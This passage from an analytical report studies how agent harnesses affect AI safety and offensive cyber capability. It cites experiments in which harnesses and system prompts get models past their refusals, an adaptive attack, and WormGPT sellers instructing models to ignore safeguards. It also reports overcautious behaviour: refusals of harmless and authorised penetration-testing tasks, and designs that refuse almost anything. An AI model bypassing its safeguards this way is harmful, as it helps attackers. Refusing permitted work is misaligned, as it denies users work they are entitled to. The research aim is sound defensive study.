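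The comparison favors MOSAIC because the baseline agents had no refusal tool and no safety-reasoning step. With MOSAIC, the benchmark's harm score, which measures how much of a harmful task the agent carries out, fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o but only from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5. Without MOSAIC, GPT-5 scored 0.68 on the harmless versions of the tasks, so it was probably already holding back on the harmful ones in some way that the benchmark didn't count as refusing. MOSAIC also increased refusals of harmless tasks, from zero to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5.

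Agarwal and colleagues also retrained three smaller open models to use MOSAIC, so those results don't isolate the harness's effect. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 87% of harmful tasks with the full system, but 59% when it had the refusal tool without a separate safety check. A refusal tool seems to work better when something also prompts the model to consider refusing.

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) automated the search for safer designs. It began with seven standard multi-agent harnesses, such as one in which several copies of a model debate the answer. Over 20 generations, a language model wrote new harnesses by altering or combining the best ones, and the program tested each for capability and for safety against prompts meant to elicit harmful answers.

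The seven starting designs had safety scores ranging from 18% to 41%, although none was designed to make the model misbehave. The search raised safety by an average of 79.4% relative to the best starting design, but results varied widely across the three runs. The selected designs scored 86%, 84% and 49%.

Some of the evolved harnesses got high safety scores by refusing almost anything outside their subject. One scored 95% for safety, but its helpfulness score fell to 50%. Rosser and Foerster excluded such designs when choosing the best. They report that capability held steady or improved, but this overstates the result for the design that reached 86%. It scored 62% on the reading test used in its own run, lower than six of the seven designs the search started from. When they reversed the safety objective, the same search found harnesses that made the model easier to attack.

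### The refusals in the ARTEMIS trial

Shahriar and colleagues make the stronger claim that the power of offensive agents comes from the harness and not the model, because the model often refuses the same task when prompted directly. The results of the ARTEMIS trial are a less clear example of this than they first appear.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran several agents against a university's network with the university's agreement. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, refused the task, as did MAPTA, a harness built for security testing, running GPT-5. The ARTEMIS harness used the same two models in separate runs, and neither refused. Lin and colleagues take this to suggest that the harness's design and prompts got past the models' refusals.

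However, these refusals happened inside two other harnesses, and the trial didn't test any model without a harness. GPT-5 also carried out the task in two harnesses besides ARTEMIS, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in one. MAPTA accepts only a list of targets, so it never received the written instructions that ARTEMIS did. Several other models also supervised Claude Sonnet 4 in its ARTEMIS run. The trial shows that a model can refuse in one harness and comply in another, but not that it would refuse without a harness.

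Refusal may not be the usual response. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested eight leading models as agents on attacks against websites and found that six almost never refused. In the ARTEMIS trial, the agents that refused were arguably wrong to do so, since the university had consented to the test.

### Small averages and large exceptions

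GPT-5.2 is the only model that Gringras and Lee et al. both tested. Its safety score fell by 0.8 to 6.9 points in Gringras's harnesses. Its compliance with direct harmful requests rose by 0 to 70 points in Lee et al.'s harnesses.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Gringras tested generic harnesses with few tools, mostly on questions about bias, truthfulness or sycophancy. Lee and colleagues tested only harmful requests, using specialised harnesses that tell the model a good deal about its scientific work. A model could easily become more willing to answer a chemistry request in that setting without becoming more biased.

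The typical effect is also modest in both studies when nobody is attacking the model. Across the 20 model-harness pairs that Lee and colleagues tested, compliance with direct requests rose by an average of 9.5 points. DrugAgent accounts for about 70% of that rise, and compliance didn't rise at all in half the pairs. But under the adaptive attack, it rose in 19 of the 20 pairs, by 29 points on average.

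*OpenART* (2026) attributes 25.2% of the variation in attack success among 75 harness-model pairs to the harness and 73.6% to the model. The harness's share isn't comparable with Gringras's 0.5%, because it is a share of the variation between whole systems, while Gringras's figure is a share of the variation between single answers.

The relevant figure depends on who is choosing the harness. A company that picks one for its customer-service agent without considering safety will probably get close to average safety, and can test the agent before release. Someone seeking harmful help can try five harnesses and keep the one that works, so for misuse the worst pairing of model and harness is more informative than the average.

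### Which part of the harness is responsible

Nobody knows in general which part of a harness causes these changes, because most experiments compare whole harnesses. Gringras says that the main comparison can't separate the effect of how the calls are arranged from the effect of the prompts inside them.

A follow-up by Gringras comes closest to doing so. It kept the same chain of four calls and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. With minimal instructions, every model's score on the bias test changed by less than 4 points. With instructions that pressed the model hard to look for bias, all six models' scores fell by 2 to 22 points, because the models started answering that a question couldn't be settled even when the passage contained the answer. Pressing them to look for misconceptions raised every model's truthfulness score. So the wording mattered more than the number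 of calls, and wording meant to improve safety could lower a safety score.

Lee and colleagues tried removing parts from two of their harnesses, STELLA and Biomni. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 gave harmful help on 54% of requests in STELLA. The rate was 52% with STELLA's external tools switched off and 56% with its memory switched off. Removing Biomni's tools raised the rate for GPT-5.5 from 56% to 60% but lowered it for GPT-6-Luna from 28% to 22%, still far above the 2% for GPT-6-Luna alone. They regard these trials as exploratory because the parts of a harness depend on one another, and removing one can disrupt the rest.

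On this evidence, the most likely cause is the text the model reads at each step. This is a guess, and a proper test would put identical instructions into several different architectures. Even if the guess is right, the architecture would still be partly responsible, because it affects what text the model receives in each call. Map-reduce workers lost the answer options because of how the harness divides up a task. ARTEMIS similarly writes a new system prompt for each sub-agent, and a sub-agent that sees one small technical job may have less reason to refuse than a model that sees the whole attack. Lin and colleagues didn't test that possibility.

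The experiments also leave gaps because they mostly record how models respond to questions and harmful requests. Gringras did not test for deception or assistance with cyberattacks. A model's answers to a bias test are weak evidence of whether it would copy files without being asked.

### What this means for the neutrality argument

These results don't refute the narrow claim that one can't tell a benign run from a harmful one by looking at how the parts are arranged. DrugAgent is a tool for drug discovery, and most people who run it presumably use it for that purpose.

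The harness affects how safely a model behaves, so the broader claim that it makes no difference is false. With the model's weights unchanged, one harness can raise harmful compliance from 2% to 72%, and another can make a model refuse most of the harmful tasks it is given. It is less clear how far this counts against the narrow claim that architecture itself is neutral. MOSAIC's refusal step is a control, which the narrow claim sets aside. Map-reduce does show the arrangement changing the outcome, but part of that change comes from the test. The large increases in harmful chemistry could be due to the instructions, which are configuration. The arrangement alone may therefore be nearly neutral.

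The results are also evidence against labelling architectures as safe or unsafe, since map-reduce made one model more sycophantic and another less so. Gringras and Lee et al. both conclude that developers should test the combination of model and harness that people will use. Lee et al. add that developers should repeat the tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or control logic change. This is harder for open-source agents, because users can change any of these after the developer has finished testing.

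## Capability: what an agent can bring about

Swapping the model inside an agent can change what the agent can do, as well as how readily it refuses requests. An agent's capability is what it can bring about with its model, tools, access and budget. A serious weakness in any one of these can severely limit the agent, however strong the others are. A highly capable model can't break into anything without a network connection, and neither can a well-connected agent whose model misreads every scan.

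In the ARTEMIS trial, Lin and colleagues also had ten human professionals test the university's network, and tools affected what the agent and the humans each found. Eight of the humans found a serious weakness in a web page for controlling Windows machines remotely. ARTEMIS missed it because it worked from a command line and struggled with graphical pages. But ARTEMIS used the command line to break into an old server that the humans had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

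The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effects of budget and model separately. It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated networks, including one that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger gain than the tenfold budget increase produced.

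Access is easy to overlook because people often supply it. The operator in Thailand was already inside the ministry's network when Hermes started, and these simulations also begin after the attacker has gained access.

### How much comes from the model and how much from the harness

Shahriar and colleagues claim that offensive power comes from the harness. They base this partly on refusals, but a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Their better evidence is HPTSA, a system that attacks websites with a planner and a team of sub-agents, each specialising in one type of weakness. Without this coordination, its success rate on a single attempt fell by a factor of 13.

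By contrast, Happe and Cito (2026) write in *Cochise* that the offensive capability of their harness for penetration-testing research comes from the models. They base this on the harness's small size. Cochise has 630 lines of code, about a third as many as the core of the smallest of three comparable systems. A planner keeps a list of tasks and hands them one at a time to an executor, which runs commands, reads the output and corrects its mistakes.

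They tested it on a practice network of Windows servers with three domains (groups of machines and accounts administered together). Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three domains in three of five runs. Opus was faster, at about 38 accounts an hour compared with Gemini's 16, but it cost 74 cents per account compared with Gemini's 11.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Cochise improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025. The paper doesn't specify which measure of success improved or whether the harness also changed, so the figure is less precise than it looks.

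A small harness can still affect what an agent achieves. In pilot runs on the same practice network, Happe and Cito tried mini-SWE-agent, which is even simpler than Cochise. It managed the first break-in but not the longer chain of attacks needed to take over the network. They tried it with only one model, but the result suggests that Cochise's planner helped.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the HPTSA experiment removed part of a harness, while the Cochise comparison changed the model. If capability is a product of model and harness, it can't be split into a share from each, just as a rectangle's area can't be split into a share from its width and a share from its height. One can only measure how much capability changes when the model or the harness changes.

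The ARTEMIS trial allows both comparisons on one network. Lin and colleagues scored each agent on the severity and technical difficulty of the weaknesses it found. With GPT-5 as the model, a simple harness called CyAgent scored 19.4, OpenAI's Codex scored 38.6 and ARTEMIS scored 53.2. A version of ARTEMIS that used a mixture of other models scored 95.2. Changing the harness multiplied the score by up to 2.7, and changing the models multiplied it by 1.8.

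On Cybench, a set of self-contained security puzzles, the harness made almost no difference. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but helps a model plan and keep working through long tasks. In a follow-up, they gave ARTEMIS, running GPT-5, hints about four weaknesses it had missed. It found all four, so it had been able to exploit them but hadn't recognised them.

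The harness probably matters most when a model has the knowledge for a long task but loses track of what it is doing. As models improve, they need less of this help, and Happe and Cito say that simple harnesses with better models have gradually replaced the complicated early ones. They expect complicated harnesses to remain useful for smaller models, including open ones that people run on their own computers.

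An agent can therefore become more dangerous or more useful without anyone changing its code. Its makers can't say definitively what it can do, because they don't know which model someone will connect to it later.

### Agents against professionals and hardened networks

The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall in the trial, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a human tester. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour but beat only five of the professionals. Shahriar and colleagues give the stronger version's rank beside the GPT-5 version's price, which makes the result sound better than it was.

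ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the human testers. Of the reports it submitted, 55% were valid for the GPT-5 version and 82% for the stronger version, while eight of the ten people submitted only valid ones. In one case, ARTEMIS treated a page's normal response as proof of a successful log-in, when the site had sent it back to the log-in page. The test conditions were also unusual because the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

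The models in that trial are now more than a year old. In spring 2026, AISI found that a version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete the institute's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has separate corporate, management and research sections, protected internal traffic and software that watches for attacks. AISI did not plan a route through it. The agents received no passwords, and their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems.

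GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cybersecurity test Zero Energy in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The result is good evidence of what these models can do inside a network that nobody is watching. It is weaker evidence of whether they can break in, because a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected services from the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and there was no security team to respond. However, the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift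 in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

A test that one model always fails and another always passes also exaggerates the difference between them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra at finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. These gains are large, but their ratio depends heavily on the difficulty of the challenges. Cochise's factor of 16 to 25 could partly reflect a test that older models had only just begun to pass.

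### The same skills in attack and defence

Zero Energy would work equally well as an advertisement for a penetration-testing service. Most offensive skills have a defensive counterpart that draws on much the same knowledge:

| Skill | Use in an attack | Use in defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Learning which systems a target runs | Keeping track of one's own exposed systems and likely attackers |
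| Finding weaknesses | Getting in through them | Repairing them first |
| Writing security software | Building malware | Building tools that detect or block it |
| Operating security tools | Moving through someone else's network | Running and checking one's own protections |
| Knowing how monitoring works | Staying hidden | Spotting an intruder |

Happe and Cito say that Cochise can do ordinary system administration if given a standard Linux machine and a different prompt. AISI has used a model to look for faults in a shared computing system, a task that draws on the multi-step skills its simulations measure. For under £150 in tokens, the model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. The same finding would have been useful to an intruder, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

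Capability is therefore poor evidence of whether an agent is benign, but it is still some evidence, because some capabilities in the table have fewer benign uses than others. Someone testing a company's alarms needs an agent that can stay hidden, but most administrators don't. Shahriar and colleagues describe MalGEN, a research system for studying malware. About half of its samples got past every scanner on the VirusTotal checking service. Its makers present it as a defensive project, and it may be one, but an agent that specialises in evasion has fewer innocent users than one that finds weaknesses in general.

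### Serious harm from ordinary skill

An agent's capability limits how much harm it could do. An agent that can't get past a bank's defences won't rob the bank, whatever its user wants. But the limit also depends on the target, and many targets are poorly defended.

JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in July 2026, shows how little skill an agent may need to cause serious harm. In a ransomware attack, someone disables a victim's systems or data and demands payment. Happe and colleagues call JadePuffer the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely, though a person chose the target. The agent did serious damage using known weaknesses and ordinary techniques. It needed a person to direct it toward harm and enough skill to succeed against this victim, but far less inventiveness than Zero Energy demanded.

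"Low capability" here means low by the standards of 2026. GPT-4o, which averaged fewer than two of the 32 steps in AISI's simulation, would probably have made no progress. But some less powerful models now have the skill that JadePuffer needed. Gemini 3 Flash took over accounts for 11 cents each in Happe and Cito's practice network, which they compare to that of a badly maintained small or medium-sized business.

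An attacker who doesn't care which business they break into can also make up for a weak model with more attempts. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a 100-million-token run in its simulations as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights are open. If, for illustration, the cheaper model succeeded against one real business in 100, each break-in would cost the attacker $119, which is little compared with a typical ransom. Limits on the most capable models would not affect this kind of attack.

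### When releasing an agent does more good than harm

If the same capability serves both sides, the effect of releasing an agent depends on how many people are on each side and how much difference it makes to them. A simple formula is:

Net effect = (defenders × extra benefit each) − (attackers × extra harm each)

As with marginal risk, "extra" means compared with the tools each group already has. The numbers of defenders and attackers include only those who would use the agent. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

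| Case | Defenders × extra benefit | Attackers × extra harm | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10,000 × $500 = $5m | 100 × $20,000 = $2m | +$3m |
| Fewer defenders use it | 3,000 × $500 = $1.5m | 100 × $20,000 = $2m | −$0.5m |
| A better model helps both sides tenfold | 10,000 × $5,000 = $50m | 100 × $200,000 = $20m | +$30m |
| A better model helps defenders threefold and attackers tenfold | 10,000 × $1,500 = $15m | 100 × $200,000 = $20m | −$5m |
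| Defenders already have most of the benefit | 10,000 × $100 = $1m | 100 × $20,000 = $2m | −$1m |

In the starting case, the agent's net effect changes from beneficial to harmful if fewer than 4,000 defenders use it, if more than 250 attackers do, or if each attacker does more than $50,000 of extra harm. Greater capability that helps both sides in proportion makes the net effect larger but doesn't change whether it is beneficial or harmful. That can change when one side is able to make better use of the improvement, as attackers are when defenders are slow to make repairs.

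The last row is less intuitive. If a programme has already given defenders early access, a general release helps attackers a lot but defenders only a little. That is a reason to keep restricting the agent, although the early access may also have let defenders fix some weaknesses that attackers would have used.

What attackers could do without the release also changes. If they could already get nearly the same help from an open model, the release might add only $2,000 of harm per attacker, and the starting case would improve to +$4.8 million. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted by Help Net Security, estimates that open models are four to six months behind the best ones and expects them to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027. The Decoder reports a gap of about seven months on AISI's 32-step simulation. A release that does net harm today could therefore be close to neutral in a year,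 but only because attackers would have the capability anyway by then.

The formula is crude. Averages obscure rare but severe harm, such as one attacker shutting down a hospital, and the businesses that suffer the extra harm may not be the ones that benefit. For a general-purpose agent such as Hermes, the first term should include everyone who finds it useful, most of whom have nothing to do with security. The formula also leaves out accidents, hijacking and overreach, through which well-meaning users can cause harm.

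### Which side gains

Happe and colleagues think that attackers gain in the short term, though defenders may catch up later. One of their examples is cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices. People flooded its maintainers with AI-written reports of security flaws that didn't exist. A plausible false report takes seconds to write but may take an expert hours to reject. In early 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

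But the reports to cURL later became useful to defenders. They improved so much that its lead developer described spending hours a day on good ones. Happe and colleagues also cite Mozilla, which made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and credited Claude Mythos Preview with many of them. Anthropic had restricted access to that model, so the Firefox example shows how much defenders can gain from a model that most attackers lack, but not what happens when both sides have it.

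Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) agree that agents upset the current balance between attackers and defenders, but conclude in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need more offensive capability. They argue that defenders have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers, which meant that designing an attack for a small or obscure target was rarely worthwhile. Agents make such attacks cheap, and an attacker needs only a few successes to profit. Safeguards won't prevent this, they argue, because attackers can remove them from open models or train their own models. They therefore recommend that defenders build agents that attack, and use them to predict which weaknesses real attackers will exploit.

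Zhuo and colleagues would confine such agents to audited simulated networks rather than give them to everyone, and would use the lessons to build agents that can only defend. In terms of the formula, they want to raise the benefit to defenders while keeping the number of attackers with access near zero.

They argue that access controls fail because models leak or other people rebuild them, yet their plan relies on access controls to contain the offensive agents. They could reply that a leak would matter little if attackers were about to build the same thing anyway. Their case would then depend on how far behind the attackers are, since a leak would be much worse if they were several years behind rather than several months. Agents that can only defend may also be hard to make because attack and defense share so many skills, whereas a list of repairs is easier to keep defensive.

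Lin and colleagues favour open release, and published ARTEMIS. They argue that releasing it will help organisations that can't afford human testers, and that it adds little risk because similar tools already exist and new ones are easy to make. The claim that similar tools already exist fits poorly with their results, since ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as an existing harness with the same model. Their point that new tools are easy to make is stronger, especially now that a 630-line harness can take over a practice network.

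Happe and Cito defend publishing Cochise by arguing that attackers usually use off-the-shelf tools instead of building their own. That gives reason to expect few attackers to adapt a research prototype, but a polished agent that anyone can download is an off-the-shelf tool, as was Hermes, which the ministry's intruder used.

On current evidence, attackers probably gain more at first wherever repairs are slow. Defenders do best when they control the software and can fix it quickly, as Mozilla does with Firefox. Haigh advises organisations to repair weaknesses within hours instead of days, but many can't. Nobody has good figures for the two "extra" terms in the formula. The Zero Energy tests measured what the models could do alone, and AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

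## Design purpose: what an agent was built to do

Changing what a system searches for can make it dangerous, even if it learns nothing new. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, for example, Urbina and colleagues (2022) describe a program their company used to design possible medicines. It proposed molecules, scored them, and learned to propose more like the ones that scored well. Predicted activity against a disease raised the score, and predicted toxicity lowered it. For a conference on the misuse of science, they made predicted toxicity raise the score instead. In less than six hours, the program listed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons.

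Nobody made any of these molecules, and turning a list of predicted poisons into a weapon would take much more work. The program also wasn't an agent, since it had no tools to act with. But its purpose was reversed without changing its architecture, which in terms of Forge's moth-spraying example is a change of input rather than technology.

A language model has no equivalent of that toxicity score. Developers train it first to predict text and then to give answers that people or other models rate highly. Neither objective specifies a task such as sorting mail or breaking into networks, so an agent's more specific purpose must come from elsewhere.

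### Where an agent's purpose is found

At least eight things can show what an agent's makers meant it to do, and some are much easier for a later user to change than others.

| Part | What it can show | How easily a later user can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training objective | What the model learned to do well | Very hard for a large language model; easy in a small specialised program like Urbina's |
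| Fine-tuning (extra training on narrower examples) | Which work the maker wanted the model to do better or more willingly | Needs some skill and money with open weights; impossible with a rented model unless the provider allows it |
| System prompt | The agent's role and goal | Takes minutes if the user runs the agent; may be out of reach in a hosted product |
| Chosen tools | The kind of work the maker expected | Easy in an open-source agent |
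| Defaults | What the maker wanted for people who change nothing | Usually one setting |
| Logging | Whether the maker expected someone to review the work | Easy on the user's own machine; out of reach if the provider keeps the logs |
| Limits on targets | Whose systems the agent is meant to touch | Easy if the user writes the list; harder if the provider checks who owns each target |
| Advertising | Which customers the maker hoped to attract | Nobody can change what the maker said, but a reseller can advertise the agent differently |

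The system prompt matters most for a general-purpose agent. Happe and colleagues compare building a penetration-testing agent to teaching students. The maker supplies methods and tools, and a prompt supplies an abstract goal. A traditional exploit, by contrast, is code written to get through one weakness, so a reader can often tell its purpose from the code.

Several of the other parts are ambiguous. Happe and colleagues recommend that makers build in logging so that people can trace what an agent did, and a maker who does so probably expects honest customers. But Hermes also logged its work in the Thai ministry's network, and investigators used those logs to learn what the intruder had done. Fine-tuning a model to refuse less looks suspicious, yet some developers do this for defenders they have vetted.

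Limits on targets seem like better evidence, because an intruder has little use for them, but they may not last. Happe and colleagues imagine a maker who builds the best available limits into a penetration-testing agent. Later, a user swaps in a stronger model, or the provider upgrades the old one, and the new model gets around the limits. The maker's purpose and code have not changed, but the agent now attacks systems it was built to leave alone.

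They argue that it would be unfair to blame the maker for this if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the new model's ability or how it would get past the limits. That is right, but the condition is hard to meet in 2026. Anyone who releases an agent with a replaceable model can expect people to connect a much better one within a year, even if the exact method of evasion is a surprise. Happe and colleagues' own recommendation suits this situation better. They want makers to publish which actions the harness is designed to refuse, which it can't reliably refuse because of the model, and what could happen if someone modifies it. Readers would learn more about an agent's purpose from such a statement than from a sentence forbidding misuse.

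### Legal tests of purpose

Courts and legislators have long had to judge the purpose of dual-use products. Many of the best-developed tests come from US copyright law, where the harm is illegal copying, so they apply to agents only by analogy. The European tests deal directly with computer crime.

The most lenient test comes from *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Film studios sued Sony because people were using its video recorders to copy television programmes. The US Supreme Court held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses" (quoted in Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). One of those uses was recording with permission. The major sports leagues and Fred Rogers, who presented a children's programme, had testified that they didn't mind viewers taping their broadcasts.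 So even under this test, whether a use was legitimate depended partly on consent.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) added a test, known as inducement, based on the distributor's conduct. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. The defendants disputed the figure and pointed to lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare. The Court held that lawful uses do not protect a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", as shown by its statements or other active steps.

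The Court's opinion, published in full by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, cites three kinds of evidence of intent. Both companies tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the music industry had sued. Neither tried to filter out copyrighted files. Both made their money from advertising, so they earned more as people shared more. The Court would not have inferred intent from the advertising income alone or the missing filters alone. The companies' knowledge of what most users were doing would not have been enough either.

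The opinion also lists universities, libraries and government agencies among the users of file-sharing networks. Another company could presumably have offered them the same code without inducing copyright infringement. Grokster and StreamCast were liable because their emails, advertisements and business plans showed that their purpose was to promote infringement.

In March 2026 the Court made intent harder to prove. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court unanimously reversed the judgment. According to Ochoa, seven of the nine justices held that a provider's intent can be shown only if it induced the infringement or offered a service "tailored to" infringement, meaning one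 without substantial lawful uses. The other two justices would have allowed other theories, such as aiding and abetting.

Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further contact with people who bought its recorders, but Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could learn which of them were infringing. The same difference separates Hermes, which people download and run themselves, from an agent whose maker hosts the model and can close users' accounts. *Cox* is a copyright case and doesn't settle what an AI company owes the victims of a break-in. If courts extended its reasoning to agents, a host that knew about misuse and did nothing would be as safe from liability as a maker that had no way of knowing.

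US law is stricter about tools for breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Section 1201, as printed in *Copyright Law of the United States*, bans supplying a tool if it is "primarily designed or produced" to get round such a lock, if it has only limited commercial purpose beyond that, or if the supplier knowingly markets it for that use. Unlike the *Sony* test, Section 1201 does not exempt a tool because it has a secondary lawful use.

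The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, uses similar words. Article 6 covers people who intentionally and without right make or supply a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to computers. It excludes the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters considered covering only tools built exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would almost never be able to prove a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool a criminal might use. They expected their compromise to leave out most dual-use tools.

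Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, liability depends on the supplier's state of mind. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending that someone use it for computer crime, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. The second offence doesn't require a criminal purpose, which creates a problem for anyone who publishes software openly. Suppose 1,000 people download an agent and each has a 1% chance of using it for a crime. The chance that at least one of them will is above 99.99%. The publisher is safe if "likely" refers to each copy, but if it refers to the program as a whole, publishers of almost every popular security tool risk prosecution. The Crown Prosecution Service addresses this partly by telling prosecutors in its guidance to consider who received the tool, for example whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of security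 professionals or posted it openly.

Germany's section 202c, from 2007, covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Security professionals feared that it would make their ordinary tools illegal, and some of them, along with a university lecturer, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court declined to take up their complaints because it read the law narrowly enough that they weren't at risk. The law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention that people use it for crime, and that intention must show outwardly, in the program itself or in how its maker sells and advertises it. It isn't enough that a program is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. The court added that a tester who obtains real malware to check a client's systems, with the client's agreement, lacks the intent that the offence requires.

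### Four agents under the tests

These tests give clear answers for some agents and poor ones for others. The table applies them to four cases, as if the copyright tests covered computer crime. The table is a rough guide to how the tests work, not a prediction of what any court would decide.

| Test | General assistant | Commercial penetration-testing agent | MalGEN | Chatbot sold to criminals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
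| Substantial lawful uses (*Sony*) | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | May pass |
| Inducement (*Grokster*) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Primary design (section 1201, Budapest Convention) | Passes | Passes if the testing is authorised | Arguable | Probably fails |
| Belief that criminal use is likely (UK) | Unclear if released openly | Depends on the customers | Depends on who receives it | Fails |
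| Outward criminal intention (Germany) | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Fails |

A general assistant such as Hermes is easy to classify because its makers built it for a wide range of tasks, and most of its functions have nothing to do with security. The only real doubt comes from the British belief test.

Commercial penetration-testing agents are designed to break into computers. Happe and colleagues mention two, XBOW and the AWS Security Agent, which Amazon made generally available in March 2026. Both would count as harmful if breaking into computers were always a harmful purpose. They pass the primary-design test because breaking in is a crime only without permission, and these companies sell to organisations that want their own systems tested. So applying the test to a penetration-testing agent requires knowing both its design and whether its customers have permission from the owners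 of the systems they attack.

MalGEN, the malware generator that Shahriar and colleagues discuss as an example of dual use, is the hardest case of the four. In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) say the tool is strictly for academic, defensive and educational research, and they prohibit offensive, destructive or commercial use. They wanted to know how well existing detectors handle malicious programs unlike those in public collections. They ran MalGEN on all 1,920 combinations of 120 attack descriptions, eight small open models and two operating systems, and got 977 working programs. About 46% of these programs evaded every scanner on VirusTotal.

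That result is useful to scanner makers, and the rest of the study looks like defensive research too. Saha and Shukla ran the samples in sealed environments with no network connection, recorded how each one was made, and tested them on detectors that look at a program's behaviour. Those detectors did better, with accuracies of 65% to 78%, but still scored well below their results on ordinary test data. The samples were also uploaded to VirusTotal, which a criminal would probably avoid because the service shares samples with antivirus companies.

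But nearly all of this evidence comes from what the researchers did with MalGEN. As they describe it, the system has four stages, which plan a malicious program, write its parts, join them and package the result. No stage checks who is using the system or where the output will run. Saha and Shukla found that dividing the work among several agents raised the share of attempts that produced a working program from 30% to 51%, so the design makes the system better at producing malware. They also avoided closed models because such models often restrict malicious requests, and a criminal would have the same reason to avoid them.

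MalGEN's purpose is therefore defensive when its makers use it, but their ethics statement would not limit what a stolen copy could do. The individual samples are even harder to defend under a primary-design test, because each is a program built to do things that would be illegal on a stranger's computer. The exemptions for authorised testing protect the researchers but would not extend to someone who stole the same files.

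At the other extreme, some people sell chatbots to criminals. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023 on a hacking forum, where its seller offered it as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. Such chatbots mostly write text and code for a person to use, so many are not agents in the full sense, but their purpose is openly criminal. WormGPT's advertising alone would satisfy the inducement test and the British and German tests.

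WormGPT might pass the *Sony* test, because a chatbot that writes fraudulent emails can also write honest ones, and its seller could say that it has substantial lawful uses. Under *Grokster*, that defence fails when there is other evidence of intent. This is probably the right result, because WormGPT differs from other chatbots mainly in whom its seller meant it for.

### What one changed prompt can do

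Later versions of WormGPT show how little a seller may have to build. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under that name and found that they ran on existing models, one on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's Mixtral. The seller of the Grok version seems to have added little besides instructions to ignore the model's safeguards. Grok is a general assistant that would pass most of the tests, but a new system prompt and advertisement turned it into a product that fails most of them.

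In cases like this, the word "adapted" in the Budapest Convention and the British act allows prosecutors to pursue the person who changed the agent and not its original maker. The British act also defines an "article" to include any program or data in electronic form, so a text file of instructions could count by itself. Someone who sells prompts that make ordinary assistants break into computers could commit an offence without supplying an assistant.

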